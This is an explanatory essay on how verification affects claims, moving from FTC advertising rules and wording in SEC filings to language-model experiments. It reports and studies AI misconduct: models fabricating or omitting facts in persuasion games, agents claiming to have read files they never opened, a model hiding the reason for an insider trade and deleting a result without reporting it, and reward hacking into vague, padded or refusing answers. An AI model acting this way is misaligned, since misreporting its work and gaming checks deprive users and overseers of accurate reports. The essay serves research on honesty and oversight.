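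From 1977, an FTC order barred the sugar company C&H from calling its white sugar better than or different from other sugar without proof. Such proof would be hard to find, because all white sugar is 99.9 percent sucrose. C&H's competitors were under no such order. In 1988, C&H and American Crystal each had a little over 30 percent of the Minneapolis market. American Crystal then advertised its sugar as superior, and by the time C&H asked the FTC for relief, C&H's share had fallen to 18 percent and American Crystal's had risen to 55 percent. In 1995 the FTC relaxed the order to allow subjective boasts, but C&H still needed proof for comparisons of health, safety, nutritional quality or purity.

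In the terms of the earlier model, the boast was worth more than the truth that one white sugar is much like another. But C&H supplied the figures itself to get the order changed. Roscoe Starek, a commissioner who agreed with the outcome, called the evidence "flimsy", partly because C&H had not ruled out changes in price. The case is better evidence that sugar companies believed puffery worked than that it won them customers.

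The exemption for puffery has limits. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery when a company used it to sell a television antenna. The FTC's *In the Matter of Sorga, Inc* (1981) barred an advertising agency from using words such as "highly" or "extremely" with "effective" to promote a contraceptive.

The FTC went further with environmental claims. It asked consumers what they understood by words such as "green" and "eco-friendly". According to Tushnet, 61 percent thought the product was made from recycled materials, 59 percent thought it was recyclable, and 27 percent thought it did no environmental harm. The FTC in effect treated the vague words as making all of these specific claims. Few companies could prove them all, so it told companies not to use such words without qualification.

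### What happened to advertising

Researchers have to look at what advertisements claimed to find out whether the evidence rule made advertisers vaguer. Healey and Kassarjian (1983) examined the claims in magazine advertisements in *Advertising Substantiation and Advertiser Response*. Economists have mostly studied the advertising business instead.

Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising?*, examined how heavily companies advertised, which media they chose, how media companies' wealth changed, and how well new competitors did. If consumers trust advertisements more, each one should sell more, and new brands without a reputation should attract buyers more easily. They concluded that the program had made advertising more credible.

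That doesn't settle whether advertising became more specific. Consumers might trust factual claims more because advertisers need proof for them, even as advertisers make fewer such claims. None of the four measures counts claims, so the study is weak evidence about substitution in either direction.

The rule's early effects looked larger in share prices. Richard Higgins and Fred McChesney found that the shares of 54 large advertisers beat the market by 27 percent between April 1970 and July 1972. Shares in four large advertising agencies beat it by 91 percent in little more than a year, which Higgins and McChesney attributed to the rule.

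Leffler and Sauer's 1984 paper found no extra business that would justify such a gain. The four agencies' share of the billings of the top 20 agencies fell from 23.5 percent in 1971 to 17.3 percent in 1974. Across the industry, the rule was associated with lower billings at the eight largest agencies and had no significant effect on whether clients stayed with their agency. These findings conflict with the share-price result, but not necessarily with Sauer and Leffler's later conclusion, because advertising can become more believable without making agencies richer.

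The FTC also checked only a small part of all advertising. Between 1971 and 1977 it demanded evidence from whole industries at a time, making 227 requests that led to 22 complaints. It then dropped this approach as costly and of little use. The advertising industry's own review body, set up in 1971, handled far more cases. The table is based on counts in Leffler and Sauer's conference paper.

| Period | FTC cases about evidence for claims | Cases at the industry's review body | Advertisements the body found unacceptable |
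|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | 44 | 430 | 132 |
| 1976–78 | 26 | 483 | 143 |
| 1979–81 | 17 | 435 | 138 |

The review body's figures show no rise in unsupported claims as the FTC brought fewer cases, which suggests that fear of the FTC was not the only thing restraining advertisers. But the figures depend on how many advertisements the review body's staff could examine, and advertisers may have come to fear the review body instead.

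### Companies that write for software

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and many investors now use software to read them. Automated downloads of these reports rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used 324,607 reports to test whether companies had changed their wording to suit this software. They mention that Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might react to.

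To isolate the effect of software, the researchers used the 2011 publication of Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald's dictionary of words, such as "misstatement", that signal bad news in financial writing. Quartz's *A 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* reports that investors trained many of their algorithms on it. An older general-purpose dictionary from Harvard counts words such as "liability" as negative, even though they are routine in financial reports. From 2011, companies that wanted software to rate their reports favorably had a new reason to avoid the words on the finance list but not those on the Harvard list.

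Cao and colleagues compared companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads with companies whose reports attracted few, before and after 2011. Until then, the two groups' use of words from the finance list, relative to the Harvard list, had followed similar trends. Afterwards, companies with more automated readers cut the finance words by more. A difference of one standard deviation in automated downloads was associated with about one fewer negative word per thousand, compared with an average of about 16. The use of Harvard words did not fall and may have risen slightly, which suggests that managers were swapping in synonyms.

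The words whose use fell most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined". The result held when the researchers accounted for restated accounts, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, so it does not seem to be due only to companies having less bad news after the financial crisis. Software readership was higher for large and heavily traded companies, so an unrelated change among those companies could have produced the same pattern, but only if it arrived at about the same time as the list and affected the list's words but not Harvard's.

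Companies also seem to have weighed the benefits of avoiding negative words against the risks. Those that needed to raise more money avoided them more, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less.

Companies with more automated readers also cut words that express uncertainty, such as "approximate", "possibly" and "could", and emphatic words, such as "always" and "must". The change was therefore not a move towards hedging. The software scored tone, not truth, so a company could improve its score without changing any factual claim. For example, a company could write that profits "were lower" instead of "declined" and still make the same verifiable claim.

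The score became less useful to investors while companies were adapting to it. After 2011, negative words from the list became worse at predicting share returns, but adaptation may not be the cause, because such predictors often weaken once researchers publish them. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* found that the listed words became less negative over time in annual reports.

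Cao and colleagues repeated their test with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that takes account of whole sentences. After its release, companies whose investors had more AI expertise cut the share of sentences that a finance version of BERT rated as negative. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) points out that a large language model can read an entire annual report and find a footnote in seconds, but may not use what it finds when it judges the company. Synonyms may have little effect on such a model, but a company might still benefit from putting bad news where the model gives it little weight. Cao and colleagues' results can't show whether companies have tried this, because the data end in 2019, before investors could ask a chatbot about a report.

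The clearest sign of vagueness in company reports is in their statements about the companies' own use of AI. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that passages mentioning AI grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI in use grew only about threefold. Companies added general statements about AI without dropping the specific ones. But the study did not test whether fear of being checked contributed to this pattern, and some companies may have described little use because they had only plans for AI.

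### From advertising to politics

The puffery exemption closely resembles PolitiFact's refusal to rate opinions and vague predictions, and speakers can use either to avoid being checked. A fact-checker could borrow the FTC's approach to "eco-friendly" by asking voters what they think "the economy is roaring back" means, then checking that meaning. If most of them took it to mean that wages had risen, the fact-checker could look up wages. But a politician might reasonably complain about being marked wrong for something they never said, and supporters and opponents might understand the same words quite differently.

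The rule that advertisers must have proof before they make a claim would be much harder to apply to politicians. PolitiFact also puts the burden of proof on the speaker, but only after the claim has reached the public, and it can't punish a politician who has no evidence. Advertisers also sue each other, and Petty's *Supplanting Government Regulation with Competitor Lawsuits* describes how these lawsuits expanded as the FTC's advertising programme shrank. A candidate can publicise an opponent's false claim, but usually can't get a court to stop it.

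Penalties for deceptive advertising have often been mild. Sam Peltzman found that an FTC complaint of deception cut a company's share value by more than 3 percent, but when the FTC won a case, the company usually just promised not to repeat the offense and consumers received no compensation. Higgins and McChesney, in *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, add that share prices did not fall when the FTC announced a case and its settlement together. They suggest that many of the claims the FTC challenged did not matter to consumers. An advertiser loses little by dropping such a claim, but a politician may have built a campaign on the claim being checked.

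## Language models told that their claims may be verified

A researcher can easily give a language model the same facts several times, change what the instructions say about checking, and compare the answers. The model's training stays fixed, so any consistent difference comes from the instructions. A researcher can't similarly ask a company to write the same annual report twice, once expecting software to read it and once not.

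The penalty is less realistic because a model loses points in a game, rather than votes or money, when someone exposes a false claim. Those points affect its behavior mainly because it has instructions to value them.

### A game with a limited number of checks

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models try to persuade one another in a game called MixTalk. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and tools can check half of them. The sender chooses which facts to state and what score to claim for each, and adds a short persuasive message. The receiver decides which claims to check, then estimates the score of every fact, including those the sender left out.

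The facts come from one of three settings, all with the same rules. In recruitment, an applicant's assistant writes to a screener, who can check a coding test score but not teamwork. In insurance, the screener can check whether a patient's clinical records are complete but not how severely the illness limits the patient. A used-car buyer can check the service record but not how comfortable the ride is.

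For some facts, the sender gains when the receiver's estimate is correct, and for others, it gains more the higher the estimate is. The sender also incurs a penalty for every claim it makes, true or false, which represents the effort of gathering evidence. If a fully reliable tool contradicts any claim, the sender's persuasion score for that round drops to zero. The receiver incurs a penalty for each check but gets full marks for accuracy if it catches a lie this way.

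Depending on the version, the receiver can make two to four checks when six facts are checkable, and three to eight when twelve are. If it used every check, chose the facts at random and had only reliable tools, it would catch a single lie about a checkable fact 25 to 67 percent of the time. Politicians face a much lower chance of being caught, although the chance in the game may be lower than calculated here because some tools are unreliable and receivers may save money by checking less.

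Under these rules, most lies about checkable facts lower the sender's expected score. Suppose all 12 facts matter equally and an honest sender would get a persuasion score of 0.6. Raising one claim from 2 to 4 adds about 0.04 if the receiver believes it, but the sender loses the whole score if caught. The lie therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being caught is below about 6.5 percent.

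### What the senders did

Mahmud and colleagues measured three ways of misleading the receiver. Each fact has a weight for how much it matters to the sender's score, and the weights add up to 1:

- omission = the total weight of the facts the sender left out
- fabrication = the sum of weight × (distance between claimed and true score), over the checkable facts it stated
- exaggeration = the same sum over the uncheckable facts it stated

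Five models played both roles, and each pairing played 90 games. The table shows how they behaved as senders. All columns except the last cover games with 12 facts.

| Sender | Omission | Fabrication | Exaggeration | Average payoff | Omission with 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
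| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Grok, Kimi and Gemini lied about checkable facts despite the penalty. GPT-5 mini behaved more like a deterred speaker. It rarely misstated anything checkable, overstated what nobody could check, and earned as much as Grok. But all these games included checks, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5 mini would have lied more without checks.

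GPT-4.1 mini, the only one of the five models that does not reason at length before answering, told no measurable lies but left out about half of what mattered. The omission score also counts favourable facts, and the charge for each claim gives even an honest sender a reason to say less, so the score doesn't show that the model was hiding bad news. Gemini's omissions look more like a lack of effort, because a language model that rated how convincing the messages were gave Gemini's about 1 out of 5 and the others' between 3.7 and 4.

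Kimi had the highest payoff with 12 facts, but with 24 the receivers caught its lies more often and Grok overtook it. One reason may be that a single exposed lie reduces the sender's score to zero. Suppose a sender lies about half of the checkable facts and the receiver checks a third of them at random. At these rates, the receiver catches at least one lie 80 percent of the time with six checkable facts and 97 percent of the time with twelve.

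Grok fabricated about as much as Kimi in the longer games, but receivers caught Grok far less often. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that Grok was more selective about what it left out.

### Removing the checks or making them certain

Mahmud and colleagues replayed the game under two other sets of rules to see how much the checks mattered, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. In the cheap-talk version, the receiver had no tools and the sender paid nothing for its claims. In the disclosure version, the receiver saw the true score of every fact the sender mentioned.

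Fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply in the cheap-talk version. In the disclosure version, the sender largely stopped fabricating and instead revealed only the favourable facts. The Cologne advisors made a similar substitution when they feigned ignorance to avoid a fine. Even so, the receiver's estimates were most accurate in the disclosure version and least accurate in the cheap-talk version.

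Fabrication largely stopped only when exposure was certain. Grok kept misstating checkable facts when the number of checks was limited, which is closer to what politicians face. The disclosure version doesn't really test deterrence, because a lie is useless when the receiver can already see the truth, whatever the penalty. Exaggerating an uncheckable quality such as teamwork is equally useless there, so a speaker can evade only by staying silent.

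The comparison with cheap talk has a different problem, because cheap talk removed both the checks and the charge for claims. A sender that isn't charged for claims will probably make more of them, including more false ones, so some of the rise in fabrication may have nothing to do with checking.

The instructions also encouraged omission by telling the sender to maximise its payoff and to give plausible reasons for anything it left out, such as privacy or a document that wasn't available yet. The experiment is good evidence that a model can switch from lying to omission when told to maximise its payoff, but much weaker evidence that it would do so without that instruction. The comparison of rules also involved only one pair of models, and newer models have since surpassed both.

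### How the receivers treated silence

In the games with 12 facts, receivers guessed only slightly below the average for facts the sender left out. With 24 facts, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini guessed almost exactly the average, as though they inferred nothing from the omission. People in laboratory experiments were also too trusting when senders left facts out, but in MixTalk some trust is reasonable because speaking reduces a sender's payoff.

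Receivers were more suspicious of the claims senders did make. GPT-5 mini often gave estimates that differed from the sender's claims, and about two-fifths of those claims, by weight, were true. That makes honesty less rewarding, much as a fact-checker does when it wrongly judges true statements false. The measure is strict, though, because it counts an estimate even one point away from the claim as disbelief.

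Mahmud and colleagues then had Grok act as a receiver and gave it advice based on which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent. Its checking costs fell by up to 18.7 percent, and its estimates were no less accurate. But the researchers reused the senders' old messages, so the senders could not exploit the lighter checking.

### Changing the stated chance of being caught

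The number of checks varied between versions of MixTalk, but so did the costs, the reliability of the tools and the sender's goals, so the results can't show how quickly lying falls as detection becomes more likely. A direct test would tell the model that the chance of a check was, say, 1, 10 or 50 percent and keep everything else the same.

In a similar 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, now several generations old, manage a simulated stock portfolio and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager. The researchers also varied how risky the trade appeared, among other changes to the setting.

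That design is better suited to studying misconduct than false claims. If a higher risk deters the model from the trade, the model has less to hide and will lie less often, even if it is no more honest. To isolate the effect on claims, a researcher would have to start after the illegal trade and vary only the chance that someone checks the model's report.

Comparisons between fields give rougher evidence. *DecepEval* (2026) tested models in 28 work scenarios, with and without an inducement to deceive. With the inducement, they deceived in 37.2 percent of software engineering cases, the lowest rate of any field, and in 74.3 percent of cases in medicine and the life sciences. The paper suggests that the rate is lower in software because anyone can run a program and see whether it works.

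This fits deterrence, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and models may have learned different habits for reporting on code. The inducement also raised the software rate by 27.5 percentage points, from just under 10 percent, so easy verification did not eliminate its effect.

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then expect the researchers to read every answer, whatever the instructions say about checking. A model told that nobody will check might then be as careful as one told that somebody will, which would hide a real effect. A model might also take the mention of a check as a hint about how the researchers want it to behave, which would exaggerate the effect.

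It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice. Across the 24 simulated environments in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 acted deceptively less often in those where it mentioned being tested more often. But within each environment, answers that mentioned a test were not consistently more honest, so the pattern came from differences between the environments.

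### What deployed models leave out

Models also leave out important facts in ordinary work, when nobody has mentioned a check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a separate section titled "Blocker Deception".

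OpenAI compared models rather than levels of checking, so this result is not evidence that checking causes omission. It does show why researchers need to measure omission separately. A model might accurately summarize nine files without mentioning that it couldn't open the tenth, and a fact-checker checking each sentence would find nothing false.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An experiment that warns a model about checks should therefore include a group that is only asked to report any problems. Otherwise, researchers could credit the warning with an effect that came from asking for candour. Nyhan and Reifler's letters to legislators had the same difficulty.

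AI agents can leave unfinished work out of their reports even when the omission would be easy to expose. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked 12 coding agents to review collections of files, then compared their reports with records of which files they had opened (*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, 2026). In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four-fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such misleading reports missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file. Anyone with the records could have caught the omissions, but a user who relied on the report had no obvious reason to look.

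A model may also leave something out because of who might read the report. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they had made a scientific discovery and had to report their progress to an organisation whose reports often leaked to the military. When the discovery was dangerous, GPT-5.6 left it out of 93 percent of its reports. In 57 percent of the runs it deleted the result and didn't report it. Three other models rarely deleted the discovery, and always reported the deletion when they did. GPT-5.6 may have left the discovery out to protect the public, but this meant the organisation didn't receive the most important finding.

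Omission may also be the safer way to deceive. *WOLF* (2025) had language models play Werewolf, a game in which some players hide their identity from the others. Outright lies drew attention, while omission and misdirection succeeded more often. The models labelled their own statements by type of deception, so the comparison depends on how accurate those labels were.

To spot omissions, an outside auditor needs to know what the speaker could have said. *DECOR* (2026) describes a method that starts from the facts in the material a model received and checks which ones its answer leaves out or distorts. The method also weighs how much each fact matters, since any summary has to leave something out. This is possible when the auditor has the same documents as the model, but someone fact-checking a politician's speech rarely has the briefing papers behind it.

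## Language models trained against a fact-checker

Training a model on a fact-checker's verdicts changes its behavior in ways that last even when nobody mentions checking, unlike a warning about checks. But the trainer has to convert the verdicts into a score, and a model can often raise its score without giving readers more true information.

### From an answer to a score

Most training of this kind repeats the same loop, starting from a question that calls for a long answer, such as a request for a biography:

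1. The model writes several answers to the question.
2. A second language model splits each answer into separate claims, such as "she was born in Leeds" and "she trained as a chemist".
3. A program searches the web or an encyclopedia for evidence on each claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into one score for each answer, called the reward.
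5. Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and the rest less likely.

If the fact-checker scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, so training favours the first answer and discourages the last. Checking each answer used to take too long for this kind of training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut the time from about two minutes to under five seconds by running the searches and verdicts in parallel.

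The formula in the fourth step matters most. Two quantities describe how informative and how reliable an answer is:

factual precision = true claims in the answer / all claims in the answer

factual recall = relevant true facts in the answer / all relevant true facts

Suppose a question has 30 relevant facts. An answer that makes two safe claims, both true, has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 7 percent. A longer answer that makes 20 claims, 18 of them true and relevant, has a precision of 90 percent and a recall of 60 percent. Most readers would want the longer answer, but a reward based on precision alone favours the shorter one. Under that reward, adding a claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer.

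An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly. If each claim has a 95 percent chance of being right, an answer with two claims is free of errors 90 percent of the time, and an answer with 20 claims only 36 percent of the time. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward of 1 for an answer with no unsupported sentences and 0 for any other answer. In the first model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21 to 41 percent, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7. In the second, the share rose from 21 to 51 percent and the average fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

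A language model trained against a fact-checker can raise its score by giving brief, uninformative answers. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way the trainer did not intend. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this problem and two attempts to fix it. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims directly made answers longer, but exposed a trade-off with accuracy. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, also describes plain penalties for unsupported claims as open to reward hacking. The model's developers made the penalty depend on how well the answer performed its medical task.

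### Rewards for detail and relevance

A paper by Chen and colleagues, first released in August 2025, shows how much the choice of reward matters. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Its answers to six sets of test questions averaged 45.0 percent precision and 23.5 supported claims.

The researchers first tried supervised training, in which a model imitates chosen examples. The model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, and they trained it on the most precise answer to each. Precision rose by 10.9 points, but the number of supported claims fell by more than 25 percent, to 17.5. The most precise answers tend to be short, so the model learned to write shorter answers as well as more accurate ones.

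Next came online training, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a program scores them as they arrive. The full reward had three parts:

reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × preference

The first part measures precision and the second measures detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, and is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Online training raised precision to 68.1 percent, 23.1 percentage points above the original model, and raised the number of supported claims by 23 percent, to 29.0.

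Although the paper presents a three-part reward, the model behind those headline figures was trained with λ = 0, so it received no separate reward for detail. Its answers still grew, probably because of the 1 in the denominator of the first part, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With the 1 included, the answer with two safe claims scores 2/3, or 0.67, and the answer with 18 true claims out of 20 scores 18/21, or 0.86. A shorter answer can still score higher than the 20-claim one, since seven safe claims would score 7/8, or 0.875.

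The researchers also trained versions of the model with parts of the reward removed or reweighted. The last column of the table shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward in online training | Precision | Supported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
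| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version rewarded for precision and detail alone was the most precise and made far more supported claims than the original model, but the judge ranked its answers lowest. It had learned to add true but general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The governor who talks about roads instead of jobs similarly strays from the question without saying anything a fact-checker would mark as false.

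Rewarding detail can also encourage a model to invent facts if the checking is too weak. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a model rewarded for detail as well as correctness filled its biographies with invented facts. A basic penalty from a language-model judge did not stop this, but a stronger judge that flagged more answers did.

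It is uncertain how well Chen and colleagues' gains extend to other settings. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods, including Chen and colleagues', and compared them on the same model and questions. Almost none of the results beat the untrained model by a statistically significant margin. There were two exceptions. One method had high precision because it had learned to answer in a single word or sentence, but its answers had almost no content. Chen and colleagues' method made a small gain on biographies after Amatya and colleagues discounted irrelevant claims.

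The finding by Amatya and colleagues is weak evidence against the original result, because they used a tenth of the published number of training steps and adjusted only a small add-on to the model. But they give good reason to distrust the scores. About two-fifths of the long answers contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. The untrained model also padded its answers, so training did not create the padding, but training with this reward is unlikely to remove it.

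### Checklists of what an answer should contain

To reward recall directly, a trainer needs a list of the relevant facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, had a model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the supported ones as a checklist. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small program that estimates whether a new claim is true. With the checklist and this program, they needed no searches during training, and scoring took 127 seconds per training step instead of 1,056.

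They then trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on different mixtures of the two rewards. The table shows its results on one set of test questions. Recall is the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Estimated truth only | 72.4% | 36.9% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
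| Both, in the researchers' preferred mixture | 55.2% | 68.1% |

Rewarding only truth raised precision but removed nearly half the content. The mixture raised precision less but did not reduce recall. A checklist made this way contains only facts the model could already state, so it can train the model to include more of those facts but not to learn new ones. That is arguably the right target for honesty, though answers will still omit facts the model hasn't learned.

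In *From Refuse to Richness*, other language models wrote the checklists, and the trade-off was harsher. Training on the checklist alone raised the first model's factual sentences per answer from 16.0 to 36.0 but cut the share of fully supported answers from 21 to 10 percent. Training on a mixture of support, checklist and relevance raised that share to 27 percent, with 24.9 factual sentences per answer. Both figures were higher than the original model's, but the mixture lost most of the accuracy gained with the all-or-nothing reward.

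A model trained against a checklist can reward hack by satisfying the listed items while getting worse at things the list omits, such as factual precision and conciseness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that won on the listed criteria but lost when the same class of judges compared whole answers without the list.

### Abstaining and hedging

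A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns 2q − (1 − q) points on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only if q is above two-thirds.

This training can easily make a model refuse too many questions. When Amatya and colleagues used KnowRL's published learning rate, or skipped its preparatory stage, the model collapsed into refusing. The version that KnowRL's developers released declined to answer most of a test of short factual questions, and its score rose partly because the metric ignored refusals. Another method, FLAME, also led a model to decline more questions. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent,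 but its correct answers fell from 3.4 to 3.2 percent of all questions.

A choice between answering and refusing is too coarse for long answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, compared training methods on five benchmarks, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. One model scored 65.6 before training, 30.2 after training to abstain, and 65.2 after training with a factuality reward. They then trained the model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and to build its final answer from the reliable steps. GPT-5 made the training examples by removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps. The score rose to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training from a stronger model.

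Toning down a doubtful claim is honest if the wording matches the doubt, but a model can also hedge everything to avoid being wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, uses one of the few rewards designed to penalize vagueness. Each caption is allowed a number of uncertain phrases that grows with its length, and each phrase over that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905. Five extra hedges therefore cut the reward by roughly 40 percent.

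Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show that language models can learn either to invent facts or to avoid answering, depending on the reward model used to train them. A reward model is a program trained to predict which answers people or stronger judges would prefer. Neither of the two used in the study could verify facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and the models trained on it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent, and two models trained on it left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.

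It is less clear whether factuality rewards make long answers vaguer. VeriScore, the claim-checking program behind several of these studies, extracts only verifiable claims, so a model can add sentences such as "her work was deeply influential" without changing its precision score. But Chen and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *From Refuse to Richness* counted claims and did not measure how vague the remaining sentences were. Fewer claims could mean shorter answers or vaguer ones. In early runs with the second model in *From Refuse to Richness*, the answers became much shorter, which explains at least some of the drop in claims.

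Specific claims carry a different risk, because VeriScore scores a true claim the same as a false one if it finds no evidence for it. Two members of Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97 percent of the claims it had accepted, but only 65 percent of those it had rejected. Adding an obscure true fact can therefore lower an answer's score, even though adding an empty compliment would not.

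### Checking one claim in twenty

The studies of long factual answers scored every answer, which is possible only when checking takes little effort. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered what to do when checking takes too much effort in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot whose owner would need hours to inspect each job properly. They framed part of the problem as training a system that sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is evaluated on all of them. As a simple first experiment, they proposed revealing the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts at a task such as balancing a pole.

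Suppose a trainer gives a penalty of 1 for each false claim and 0 for each true one, and the model's error rate is e. If the trainer checks each claim with probability p and divides the penalty by p, the average penalty stays the same:

average penalty = p × e × (1/p) = e

But the penalty on any one claim becomes much noisier. Its variance, a measure of how widely it scatters around the average, is

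variance = e/p − e²

With an error rate of 20 percent, checking every claim gives the penalty a variance of 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16. Checking 5 percent of claims gives 0.2/0.05 − 0.04 = 3.96, about 25 times as much, because on average 99 claims in 100 receive no penalty and the other receives a penalty of 20.

A trainer who checks one claim in twenty needs about 25 times as many claims to get an average as steady as checking every claim would give. That comes to about 25% more checks in total. Random sampling lets a trainer spread a small number of checks across many answers, but it doesn't make each check more informative.

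A quick guess at each verdict can reduce the variance. The trainer uses the guess for every claim and, when a claim is checked, adds the difference between the verdict and the guess, divided by p. The average is still correct because the checks cancel any bias in the guesses. If the guesses are right for 95 percent of claims, the variance in the example falls from 3.96 to 1.11.

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on arithmetic problems that each came with a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30 percent of the time. One reward gave half its weight to a program's guess about whether the model's answer was correct and half to whether the model copied the classmate. When trained on that reward alone, the model learned to copy almost always, and its accuracy peaked at 82 percent before falling to 32 percent by the end of training.

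The table compares this with training in which a program checked some or all of the answers. The middle column averages accuracy over all of training, so a lower figure means slower learning.

| Checking | Average accuracy during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 31.8% |
| 5%, weighted by 1/p | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| 5%, weighted, with improved guesses | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| Every answer | 96.7% | 98.2% |

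Checking 5 percent of answers took about 1,300 checks instead of 25,600 and gave nearly the same result. The guesses also relied on 4,096 answers checked in advance, so the reduction is smaller when guesses are used. The weighting was essential. When Wang used verdicts for the checked 5 percent and the reward that needed no checking for the rest, without weighting, final accuracy was only 32.0 percent, because the correct reward supplied just a twentieth of the signal and the model was still rewarded for copying.

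*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that large fines made up poorly for rare audits, though in principle they can compensate. The researchers kept the expected fine constant while varying how often two stronger reward models audited answers. A judge preferred the trained model to its starting point 66.6 percent of the time with no audits, 67.2 percent with audits of 2 percent of answers and a fine rate of 50, and 71.4 percent with audits of 20 percent and a fine rate of 5. The few answers that drew huge fines dominated each training step.

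Fines may not explain the whole gain, because more frequent audits also gave the model more scores from the better judges. When the researchers audited 5 percent of answers, the judge preferred the model 68.0 percent of the time without a fine and about 70.8 percent of the time with one. The researchers measured general quality rather than factual accuracy.

### Checks that always fall in the same place

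Dividing each penalty by p, the chance that the claim is checked, works only if that chance is known and above zero for every claim. If some claims are never checked, no weight can recover the missing penalty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an extreme case. A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to a rule, but the checker checked only the last two. Each problem included a hint with a wrong beginning but the correct last two digits. During training, the reward rose while the share of fully correct answers fell.

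By the same reasoning, a checker that reads only the opening paragraph of a biography would train a model to be accurate in opening paragraphs. The model would be like the governor who tells the truth only about crime, except that it need not work out the pattern in advance, because it can learn it by trial and error during training.

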